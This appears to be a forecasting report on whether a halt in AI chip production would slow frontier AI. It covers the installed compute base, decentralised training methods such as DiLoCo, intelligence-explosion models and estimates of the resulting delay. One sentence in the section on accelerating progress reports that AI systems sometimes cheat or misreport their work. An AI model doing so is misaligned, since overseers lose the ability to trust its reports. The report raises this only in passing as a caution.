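### The size of the installed base

Researchers count chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Chip makers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2025 and 20 million by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity then grew 2.6× in a year, which would bring the total to roughly 40 million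 by the autumn of 2026.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Working at 40% of their rated speed, 160,000 H100s could do this in 90 days. Larger groups of chips could do much more in the same time:

| Group of chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for Grok 4 | 160,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 1× |
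| Largest single site, May 2026 | 760,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 5× |
| All chips used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 5.3 × 10^27 | 11× |
| All chips running worldwide, end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 4–5 × 10^28 | 75–100× |
| All chips sold worldwide, autumn 2026 (rough) | 40 million | 1.2 × 10^29 | 250× |

The multiples are accurate only if the chips in each group work together as well as chips in one building and their owners use them for nothing else. The largest site in the table is Meta's Prometheus. Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to overtake it in July 2026 with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now describes Colossus 2 as the largest in the world.

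Newer runs have probably used more compute than Grok 4. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. That comes to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips were H100s, and more than twice that if they were as fast as a TPUv7. In the TPUv7 case, the multiples would be less than half as large if measured against Astra instead of Grok 4.

Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, one company's elevenfold headroom would last about 18 months, and the world's 250-fold headroom would last almost three and a half years.

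### Taking chips from other work

After production stopped, the number of chips in service would keep rising at first, because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI assumes a delay of three to six months between sale and use. On that assumption, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks. If the delay is still three to six months and sales have grown as estimated, 8 to 15 million H100-equivalents are now waiting to be installed. Installing them would increase the number of chips in service by between a quarter and three-fifths.

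The main obstacle to moving chips to training is cost. At $2 per chip-hour, renting a million H100s for 90 days costs $4.3 billion, and a company that took them from its customers would lose at least that much in rental value. A halt would raise rental prices, which have already risen by about 30% in 2026. Epoch AI attributes that rise mainly to buying by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Much of the world's AI hardware is used for work other than large training runs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the chips in service, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers. A developer with enough money could bid for this capacity.

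Even competitors rent chips to one another. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. But a developer that wanted most of the world's chips would have to deal with a few very large owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and several of them train their own leading models.

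Governments could overrule the companies in their own countries, so a national project might pool more hardware than any company could. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. An American project would start with roughly seven times as much compute as a Chinese one.

Longer runs are the simplest option because they need no more chips or new links. A halt would also remove one reason to keep runs short, since developers would no longer expect faster chips a few months later, though they would still expect better algorithms.

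### Ageing chips and the supply of power

If capacity grew 2.6× in the year before a halt, about 60% of it would be less than a year old when the halt began. Epoch AI says that AI chips generally last several years but that their exact lifespan is controversial. It does not subtract retired chips from its totals.

The supply of working chips would shrink gradually. If 5% of chips failed permanently each year, 77% would be left after five years. At 10% a year, 59% would be left, and at 20%, 33%. Many companies now retire working hardware because newer chips do more with the same electricity. During a halt, owners would probably repair chips that they now replace.

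Gains in algorithmic efficiency would outweigh these losses as long as efficiency kept rising at anything like its recent rate. If the loss were 20% a year, efficiency would need to rise 1.25× a year to keep effective compute constant. Even the lowest recent estimate of efficiency growth, 1.6× a year from small experiments with fixed compute, is higher.

Power would limit where the chips could run more than how many could run. Existing data centres have enough electricity for their own chips, but no single site has enough for all of them. OpenAI's data centres drew up to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, the equivalent of 16 million H100s running worldwide would have needed about 18 gigawatts. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest, has about 1.1 gigawatts. Anyone who wanted to use several million chips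 in one run would have to leave most of them where they were and connect the sites.

### Why distance matters

In ordinary training, developers divide the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and computes how each weight should change to reduce the error. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, and all make the same update before starting the next batch, so the copies stay identical throughout the run.

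A model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion gradients, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. To average them across groups, each group has to send about that much data at every step, and a long run may have 100,000 steps or more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the chips in a run update one another several times a second.

Inside a data centre, very fast cables carry this traffic. A home internet connection uploading at 60 megabits per second would take more than five hours to send 140 GB once. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years.

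Decentralised training means training one model across separate sites connected by much slower links than those inside a data centre. To make it practical, developers have to reduce how often the sites communicate or how much they send each time.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made communication much less frequent. Their method, whose name stands for "distributed low-communication", lets each site train on its own for hundreds of steps before it compares results with the others. One round works like this:

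1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps, usually several hundred, without contacting the others. The copies drift apart, so site i ends with its own weights, θ_i.
3. Each site subtracts its final weights from the starting ones. The result, θ − θ_i, records how far and in which direction its training moved every weight.
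4. The sites send these differences to one another and average them. With k sites, the average is Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θ_i).
5. An "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights. It has momentum, so it moves further when successive rounds point in the same direction.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average drop is 0.08, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. If earlier rounds had also lowered the weight, the outer optimiser's momentum would take it somewhat below 0.92. Douillard and colleagues found that this momentum made the final model much better than simple averaging did.

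Each exchange is as large as before, but there are H times fewer of them. For a model with 70 billion weights and a run of 100,000 steps, the saving looks like this:

| | Every step | Every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Data sent by each site | 14,000 TB | 28 TB | 7 TB |
| Sending time at 100 gigabits per second | 13 days | 37 minutes | 9 minutes |
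| Sending time at 1 gigabit per second | 3.5 years | 2.6 days | 16 hours |

The last column adds quantization of the differences. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so a site can keep training while it sends. The link also needs a lower peak speed, because the site never has to send the whole model at once.

Training this way makes the model somewhat less accurate, because each site runs for hundreds of steps without receiving updates from the others. In the original experiments, raising H from 50 to 1,000 steps cut communication twentyfold and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%.

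### Results up to 72 billion weights

Researchers have tested this kind of training on steadily larger models:

| Test | Largest model | Separate groups | Steps between exchanges | Less data sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 400 million weights | 8 in the main test | 500 | 500× | Slightly better than ordinary training |
| DiLoCo scaling laws | 10 billion | Not comparable | Not comparable | More than 100× | Lower loss than ordinary training |
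| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | About 400× | Weaker than a similar centralised model |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | About 100× | About equal |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 25 or fewer | 30 | About 4,400× | Close to older centralised models |

In the main test by Douillard and colleagues, which used a model with 150 million weights, eight groups reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better). Ordinary training with the same compute and the same number of steps reached 15.30. Training a single copy for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Going from eight groups to 64 used eight times as much compute and improved perplexity by less than 1%, so in that experiment joining more sites soon became a poor substitute for training longer.

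DiLoCo seems to work better for larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) derived scaling laws for DiLoCo and used them to predict results for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. As predicted, DiLoCo reached a lower loss than ordinary training on the same amount of text.

Epoch AI draws a less favourable figure from the same research: eight groups needed about 1.5 times as much compute as one group to get the same result. The two findings are compatible if the outer optimiser helps training a little while each additional group does some harm. If the penalty kept multiplying by 1.5 with each eightfold increase in groups, it would be about 1.6× for a dozen sites and 6× for 10,000. Twelve equal sites would then be worth about seven sites' compute, and 10,000 would be worth about 1,700. This is a long extrapolation from a few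 small groups.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run over the internet, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave at any time. A validator tested whether each participant's contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions.

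After every 30 steps, participants exchanged heavily compressed weight changes. From each block of 4,096 values, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It added the remainder to the next round's changes, so that information still arrived, but later. This averages 0.22 bits per weight, compared with 32 uncompressed. Each upload was about 2 GB, small enough to send in under three minutes at 100 megabits per second. But every participant also had to download the others' changes, and that traffic grows with the number of participants.

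Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2 did better on some other tests, including WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where it scored 80.4% against Covenant-72B's 75.9%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. The biggest weakness of the comparison is that LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Public training data has improved a lot since then, so decentralised training may have made Covenant-72B worse than it would otherwise have been, even though it roughly matches LLaMA-2.

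Earlier internet runs had worse results. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained on up to 112 H100s, scored 32.7% on MMLU, while the smaller LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7%. Nous Research's Consilience, which has 40 billion weights, scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would give on four-option questions. Different data and training choices could explain much of the shortfall.

All these runs were tiny compared with those of leading companies. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Its batch size and number of steps imply that, on average, no more than about 25 participants contributed at a time, or around 200 chips if each participant had eight.

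### Failures and mixed generations of chips

Delays and failures, as well as slow links, make it hard to join millions of chips. In ordinary training, all groups of chips wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop the run. If each chip is interrupted once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips will be interrupted about every 26 seconds. Most of these interruptions are temporary, so they waste time without reducing the installed base.

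*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) changes the method so that no group has to wait. Each group trains continuously and sends fragments of its model to a central program. The program combines whatever has arrived, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the result. A group that fails can rejoin later with a recent copy of the model.

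The Google researchers simulated failures on 1.2 million chips. With the chips split into eight groups, they spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a version of ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. A model with 5 billion weights did about equally well with both methods, averaging 69.8 and 69.7 on a set of text benchmarks. However, the real experiments ran on about a thousand chips, and the researchers assumed a rate of one interruption per chip per year, which they call aggressive.

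The method would also let a developer add older chips to a run during a production halt without slowing the newer ones. In another test, the researchers combined two types of Google chip, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest. In the usual arrangement, where all the chips wait for the slowest, they did useful work 84% of the time. With the new method they did useful work 100% of the time, and the trained model was about as good.

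Chips that are idle part of the time could help too. The researchers started with four groups of chips and at times added up to twelve more, simulating chips freed when customer demand falls overnight. With total compute held constant, training time fell by 38%, compared with 20% when they added the same chips to an ordinary run. A company might therefore gain some training compute from chips that serve customers during the day.

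### One company joining its own data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes decentralised training by large companies that join their own data centres from training by communities over the internet. A large company has hundreds of thousands of chips at each site, can pay for dedicated fibre-optic links, and controls all the machines.

Google has the most to gain from joining sites, because its chips are spread out. Epoch AI's records for May 2026 show 13 of Google's data centres holding about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total, about five times the 310,000 at the largest. If Epoch AI's penalty for additional groups applied at this scale, a joint run would be equivalent to one with about three times the largest site's compute.

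Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. That is enough power for roughly 6 to 9 million H100-equivalents, about half the number in service at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because a single site is easier to run.

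After a halt, linking existing sites might be cheaper than moving their chips to one large site. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by 2028, and Google plans to have 2 million at one of its sites by late 2027. Without new chips, the companies could fill these sites only by moving chips from other data centers.

Very large runs are also limited by how fast data can move between chips, even when the chips are close together. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this starts to hold back runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, though much larger batches might raise that limit. About 6.4 million H100s would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. A run on most of the world's chips would therefore perform less computation than their combined capacity, even if every owner agreed to take part.

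Epoch AI's article on the leading laboratories suggests that OpenAI's compute could grow about fourfold during 2026, from 1.7 million to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents. If the company devoted half of that to one run for 90 days and lost a third to decentralised training, the run would, by a rough estimate, be equivalent to about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 14 times the Grok 4 run, or around six times a run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is near the upper end of what Fithian's estimate implies for Astra. OpenAI rents most of its chips from cloud providers, so it could reach this only if they kept renting to it, and its customers and researchers would have only the other half of its compute.

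No company has publicly reported a joint run anywhere near this size. Scaling from the experiments to millions of chips is plausible because the links between large data centres are far better than those the internet projects used, but it is still an extrapolation to at least 10,000 times the compute.

### Many small owners on the internet

Volunteers and small companies are much further from the frontier. Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised runs. The largest active network it found, which trained Covenant-72B, was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre.

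The gap had been closing, as compute for internet runs grew about 600,000-fold from 2020, or roughly 20× a year, compared with 5× for leading models. If both trends continued, the two would meet after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will continue, because small projects would struggle to gather enough chips. To show how large these projects might become, it compares them with two existing networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing speed at its peak for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about the scale of GPT-4. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, which is worth about $30 billion, could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

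A halt would stop the leaders from extending their lead by buying new chips, so the level that small projects must reach to catch up would rise more slowly. But small projects depend on cheap or idle hardware, and in a shortage its owners could earn more by renting it to a large company. Losing access to that hardware seems likely to hurt small projects more than the leaders' slower growth helps them, at least while leading companies still want more compute.

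Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better than pre-training does. Distant machines can use a slightly outdated copy of the model to attempt problems and send back only the text. A central group of chips then uses the attempts to update the weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way with more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training. The company trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, so that larger run is not evidence about decentralised training.

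For policy, the difference between the two kinds of decentralised training matters more than the algorithm they share. A few well-known companies own the large data centres, so a government could still hold them responsible for a joint run if its rules counted all the compute used for one model rather than the compute at each site. Small owners on the internet are harder to regulate. Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways somebody could build a dangerous model on clusters too small to monitor, so it affects how small a cluster governments would need to watch. With today's methods and networks, training this way produces models well behind the frontier. Falling compute requirements would make such models more capable each year, even if the networks stopped growing.

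## Could AI systems keep improving AI software on fixed hardware?

The erosion argument is strongest if AI systems take over the research that makes AI more efficient. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, and a company can hire only so many of them. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and they would improve the software further. Progress could then speed up without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

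Existing chips could run millions of AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose more than 20 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates the number from how many tokens the chips can produce. OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI uses all its inference capacity for research.

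### Why the dividing line is 1

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. Economists express this with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r, so it doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

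Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency. Suppose also that the first doubling of cumulative research effort takes 12 months. The second doubling requires twice as much work. If r is 0.7, the workforce has grown by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62, so the second doubling takes 12 × 2 / 1.62, or 14.8 months. If r is 1.4, the workforce has grown by a factor of 2.64, so the second doubling takes 9.1 months.

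| Round | Work needed | Researchers if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 0.7 | Researchers if r = 1.4 | Months if r = 1.4 | Months with a fixed human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.0 | 1 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 14.8 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.6 | 18.2 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 48 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.3 | 22.4 | 18 | 5.2 | 96 |
| 5 | 16 | 7.0 | 27.6 | 49 | 4.0 | 192 |

If r were exactly 1, every round would take 12 months. Each round would be shorter than the last if r were above 1, and longer if r were below 1.

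Progress continues even when r is below 1. With r at 0.7, the five rounds take about eight years and raise efficiency 11-fold. A fixed human staff would need 31 years for the same gain. So even without an explosion, AI researchers could weaken the effect of a production halt much faster than human researchers would. With r at 1.4, the five rounds take just over three years and raise efficiency 128-fold.

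The acceleration could not last forever, because if r stayed at 1.4, infinitely many rounds would fit into about four years. r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Training time might slow progress earlier, since a leading model can take three months or more to train and the ninth round would last less than six weeks. Companies could avoid part of this delay by doing further post-training on a finished model.

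### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rose about 2.5× a year while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4×, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli gives inference efficiency the most weight because it determines how many AI researchers a chip can run. Most earlier estimates of r for AI used training efficiency.

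Tadepalli compares this result with one from chess programs, two from Ho and Whitfill, and two from reports for Forethought:

| Software studied | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds of software (Forethought) | – | 1–4 |
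| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include 1, largely because nobody knows how fast efficiency is rising. With staff growth of 2.4× a year, r exceeds 1 only if efficiency grows faster than that. Efficiency growth of 1.6× a year, as measured in small experiments of fixed size, would give an r of about 0.5, while the 3× and 6× estimated for frontier progress would give about 1.3 and 2.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

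In his review for Epoch AI, Ho gives 10× a year as his best guess for the rise in efficiency. Earlier estimates of r assumed 3×. He thinks this correction would raise r several-fold, though by the growth-rate formula r would only about double. He also allows that progress may have been slower in the years those estimates cover, which would make the increase smaller.

The other correction lowers r, because some gains that earlier estimates attributed to researchers came from using scale-dependent methods in larger training runs. Ho now thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before, because he expects a lack of compute to hold back research. He still sees about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year once AI research is automated.

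The downward correction matters more under a production halt, because training runs could no longer grow. But the correction applies less to progress from better data. Ho suggests that AI systems might make rapid progress just by building better practice problems for reinforcement learning.

### How quickly progress would accelerate

Even with r above 1, the speed-up could be slow or fast, depending on how well researchers can work in parallel. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses this model:

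growth rate of efficiency = c × A^(λ − β)

A is efficiency, and c is a constant. λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and r is λ / β. The paper averages Ho and Whitfill's results from three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

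A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years, and with λ at 0.5, more than three and a half. A government would have more time to notice and respond, but still not much.

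### Researchers, experiments and customers on the same chips

On a fixed installed base, AI systems doing research would compete for chips with their own experiments and with paying customers. Suppose a company has 250,000 H100s for experiments and 2,000 human researchers, or 125 chips per person. If it used 1% of the capacity in the 20-million estimate to run AI researchers, it would have about 200,000 of them, with about 1.25 chips each for experiments. Adding more AI researchers would take chips from the experiments.

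How much this matters depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would require in each case:

- If researchers and compute are substitutes, an r above 1 is enough.
- If the elasticity between them is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of labour in research. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third, the dividing line moves from 1 to 3. Eight times as many AI researchers would only double research effort, since 8^(1/3) = 2, so each doubling of cumulative effort would have to raise efficiency eightfold to keep up.
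- If they are complements, an explosion would need each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a constant human staff could have set one off without AI.

In the middle case, r has to measure the return on all research effort, including compute. By Ho and Whitfill's formula, OpenAI's total research effort grew about 3.2× a year. An efficiency gain of 3× a year then gives an r of about 0.9, and a gain of 10× a year gives about 2.0. Both are well short of the 3 this case requires.

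AI systems doing AI research might need fewer experiments than human researchers do. They could get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, or concentrate on improvements that can be tested without training runs. Nobody has measured how much compute this would save.

AI companies use some of their chips to serve paying customers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop in which better models earn more money, the money buys more compute, and the compute produces better models. A production halt would break that loop for the industry as a whole. A company could turn customers away and use the freed chips for research, but it would have to pay for staff and electricity from savings or investors' money. Little is known about how companies divide their chips today, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute goes to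 research.

### Work that still needs people

The calculations so far assume that AI systems do all the research. Tadepalli's model includes some tasks that AI systems cannot yet do, and it holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, much as a halt would. The model has an explosion only if two conditions hold. AI systems have to take over these tasks quickly enough, because otherwise they limit overall progress. Efficiency also has to rise quickly enough, because otherwise the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

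Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and the model leaves out experiment compute. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of simulations, which is a more reliable result.

Tadepalli's model also puts a limit on how much AI labour can achieve when it can do only part of the work:

maximum research effort = human effort × (1 − α)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

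α is the share of the work that AI systems can do. σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI systems can do half the work, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort about sixfold. If they can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. So most of the potential speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks.

Anthropic has published a figure similar to α. It sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. The share of work that its AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. If α were 26%, unlimited AI labour could do little more than double research effort. The comparison is rough, because AI systems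 also help people with much of the other 74%. Outsiders can't check the figure, since Anthropic has not published its task list or individual ratings.

A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but the remaining tasks may be harder to automate. By May 2026, over 80% of Anthropic's approved code came from AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review then became the constraint because it could not keep pace with the code the company's Claude models wrote.

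The same thing can happen within the software. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI systems cut the compute used by one of them a hundredfold. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on the improved step adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" like this, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI systems can also improve the other step. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in tuning inference software, and less with new model designs.

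### Has progress started to accelerate?

AI systems can now complete some research tasks that take experts hours or days. One automated system came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. But AI systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve.

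In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI was helping research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Acceleration would continue only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, compared with a fourfold increase at 15%.

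They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The conclusion would reverse if the estimate were 15% instead of 9%, and the data are too weak to exclude that.

Anthropic has also estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would require AI to raise staff productivity about ten times as much as the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Mythos is one of Anthropic's models, and the post interprets the claim to mean that people would have to work about 40 times as fast. It estimates that they would have to work about 5 times as fast, or about 8 times by its understanding of the AI Futures Project's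 model.

This disagreement is about how much research depends on compute. If the elasticity between researchers and compute is 1, a 40-fold speed-up that only doubles progress gives labour a weight of 0.19, and an explosion would require r above about 5. A fivefold speed-up with the same effect gives a weight of 0.43 and a threshold of about 2.3. Anthropic's view of its own research therefore implies that a fixed stock of chips would be a severe constraint, while Redwood Research's implies a milder one.

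Companies could settle some of this by publishing how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated research because nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures.

### A halt before or after automation

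If production had stopped before AI systems could do much of the research, people would have had to make most further improvements. Each doubling of cumulative effort would have taken longer unless companies kept hiring. AI systems would still have become better at research, but more slowly. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons to software and the rest to compute, so freezing compute would have removed more than half of that growth.

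A halt in late 2026 would come partway through this change. AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic but lead only about a quarter of its research and development. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems cannot yet design and build their own successors, and it expects the trend to lead to systems that can only "given enough compute". A halt would cut off new compute, but companies could still try to automate the remaining tasks with the chips they have. Estimates of how long that would take depend on the forecasts for each date.

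A halt would be much weaker after full automation, because the company would already have its AI researchers and the chips to run them. Even if r were too low for an explosion, replacing 2,000 people with 2 million AI researchers of equal ability would raise research effort tenfold, assuming a labour weight of one-third. Efficiency would at first improve far faster than before, but the gains would slow as ideas became harder to find.

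A late halt would also be harder to strengthen afterwards. Barnett points out that limits on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research. He adds that a government might never be able to prove to others that it had deleted every copy of those systems. Governments would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters, which he considers much harder than restricting training.

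## How long would a production halt delay more capable AI?

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a capability needs G times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far. If physical compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, effective compute grows by a factor of c × a. The number of years until it reaches the required level is

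wait = ln G / (ln c + ln a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A production halt sets c to 1, and since ln 1 is zero, the wait becomes ln G / ln a. The delay is the difference between the two.

Suppose a capability needs 100 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Training compute for leading models has grown about 5× a year. If that continues and algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year and reaches the required level in ln 100 / ln 15, or 1.7 years. If the halt freezes training compute, efficiency gains alone take ln 100 / ln 3, or 4.2 years, so the halt delays the capability by two and a half years.

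Efficiency might also improve more slowly once experiment compute and training runs stop growing. The table includes a case in which efficiency takes twice as long to double, so a gain of 3× a year becomes about 1.7×.

| Efficiency gain per year before the halt | Wait with no halt | Wait with compute frozen | Wait with compute frozen and efficiency slowed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 2.5–6.7 years |
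| 6× | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 1.2–3.8 years |
| 10× | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 0.8–2.8 years |

The faster algorithmic efficiency improves, the less a halt delays more capable AI. If efficiency improves 3× a year, growth in chips accounts for about 60% of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale). A halt removes that share and makes the wait for a given capability 2.5 times as long. If efficiency improves 10× a year, chips account for only about 40%, and the wait becomes 1.7 times as long. These multiples are the same for every capability, but the delay in years is longer for capabilities that need more effective compute. It is 1.5 times as long for a capability that needs a 1,000-fold increase as for one that needs a 100-fold increase.

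The efficiency rate is too uncertain for the formula to give a single answer. At 1.6× a year, the rate found in small experiments of fixed size, the wait with compute frozen would be almost ten years, and the delay would be more than seven.

### How gradually efficiency would slow

The slowdown would be gradual, so it is crude to assume that the rate halves on the first day of a halt. By Ho and Whitfill's formula, a halt would cut the growth of OpenAI's research effort from about 3.2× to 1.3× a year. We can use these figures for a more careful calculation if we assume that efficiency depends on all the research effort to date, raised to whatever power fits the growth rates before the halt.

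If efficiency was rising 3× a year when production stopped, the next hundredfold gain would take 12.5 years, longer than the 8.4 in the table. If it was rising 10× a year, the same gain would take 4.2 years, close to the table's 4.0. The difference is so large because the slower rate implies a lower return on research. Total research effort would have to grow about 130-fold for a hundredfold gain at the slower rate, but only tenfold at the faster one.

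Whitfill and colleagues make the stronger assumption that research on algorithms depends only on experiment compute. In their model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth eventually halves time horizon growth. Taken literally, this means a halt would eventually stop the time horizon from growing. An appendix adds human researchers to the model, and progress then continues at a reduced rate as long as companies keep hiring.

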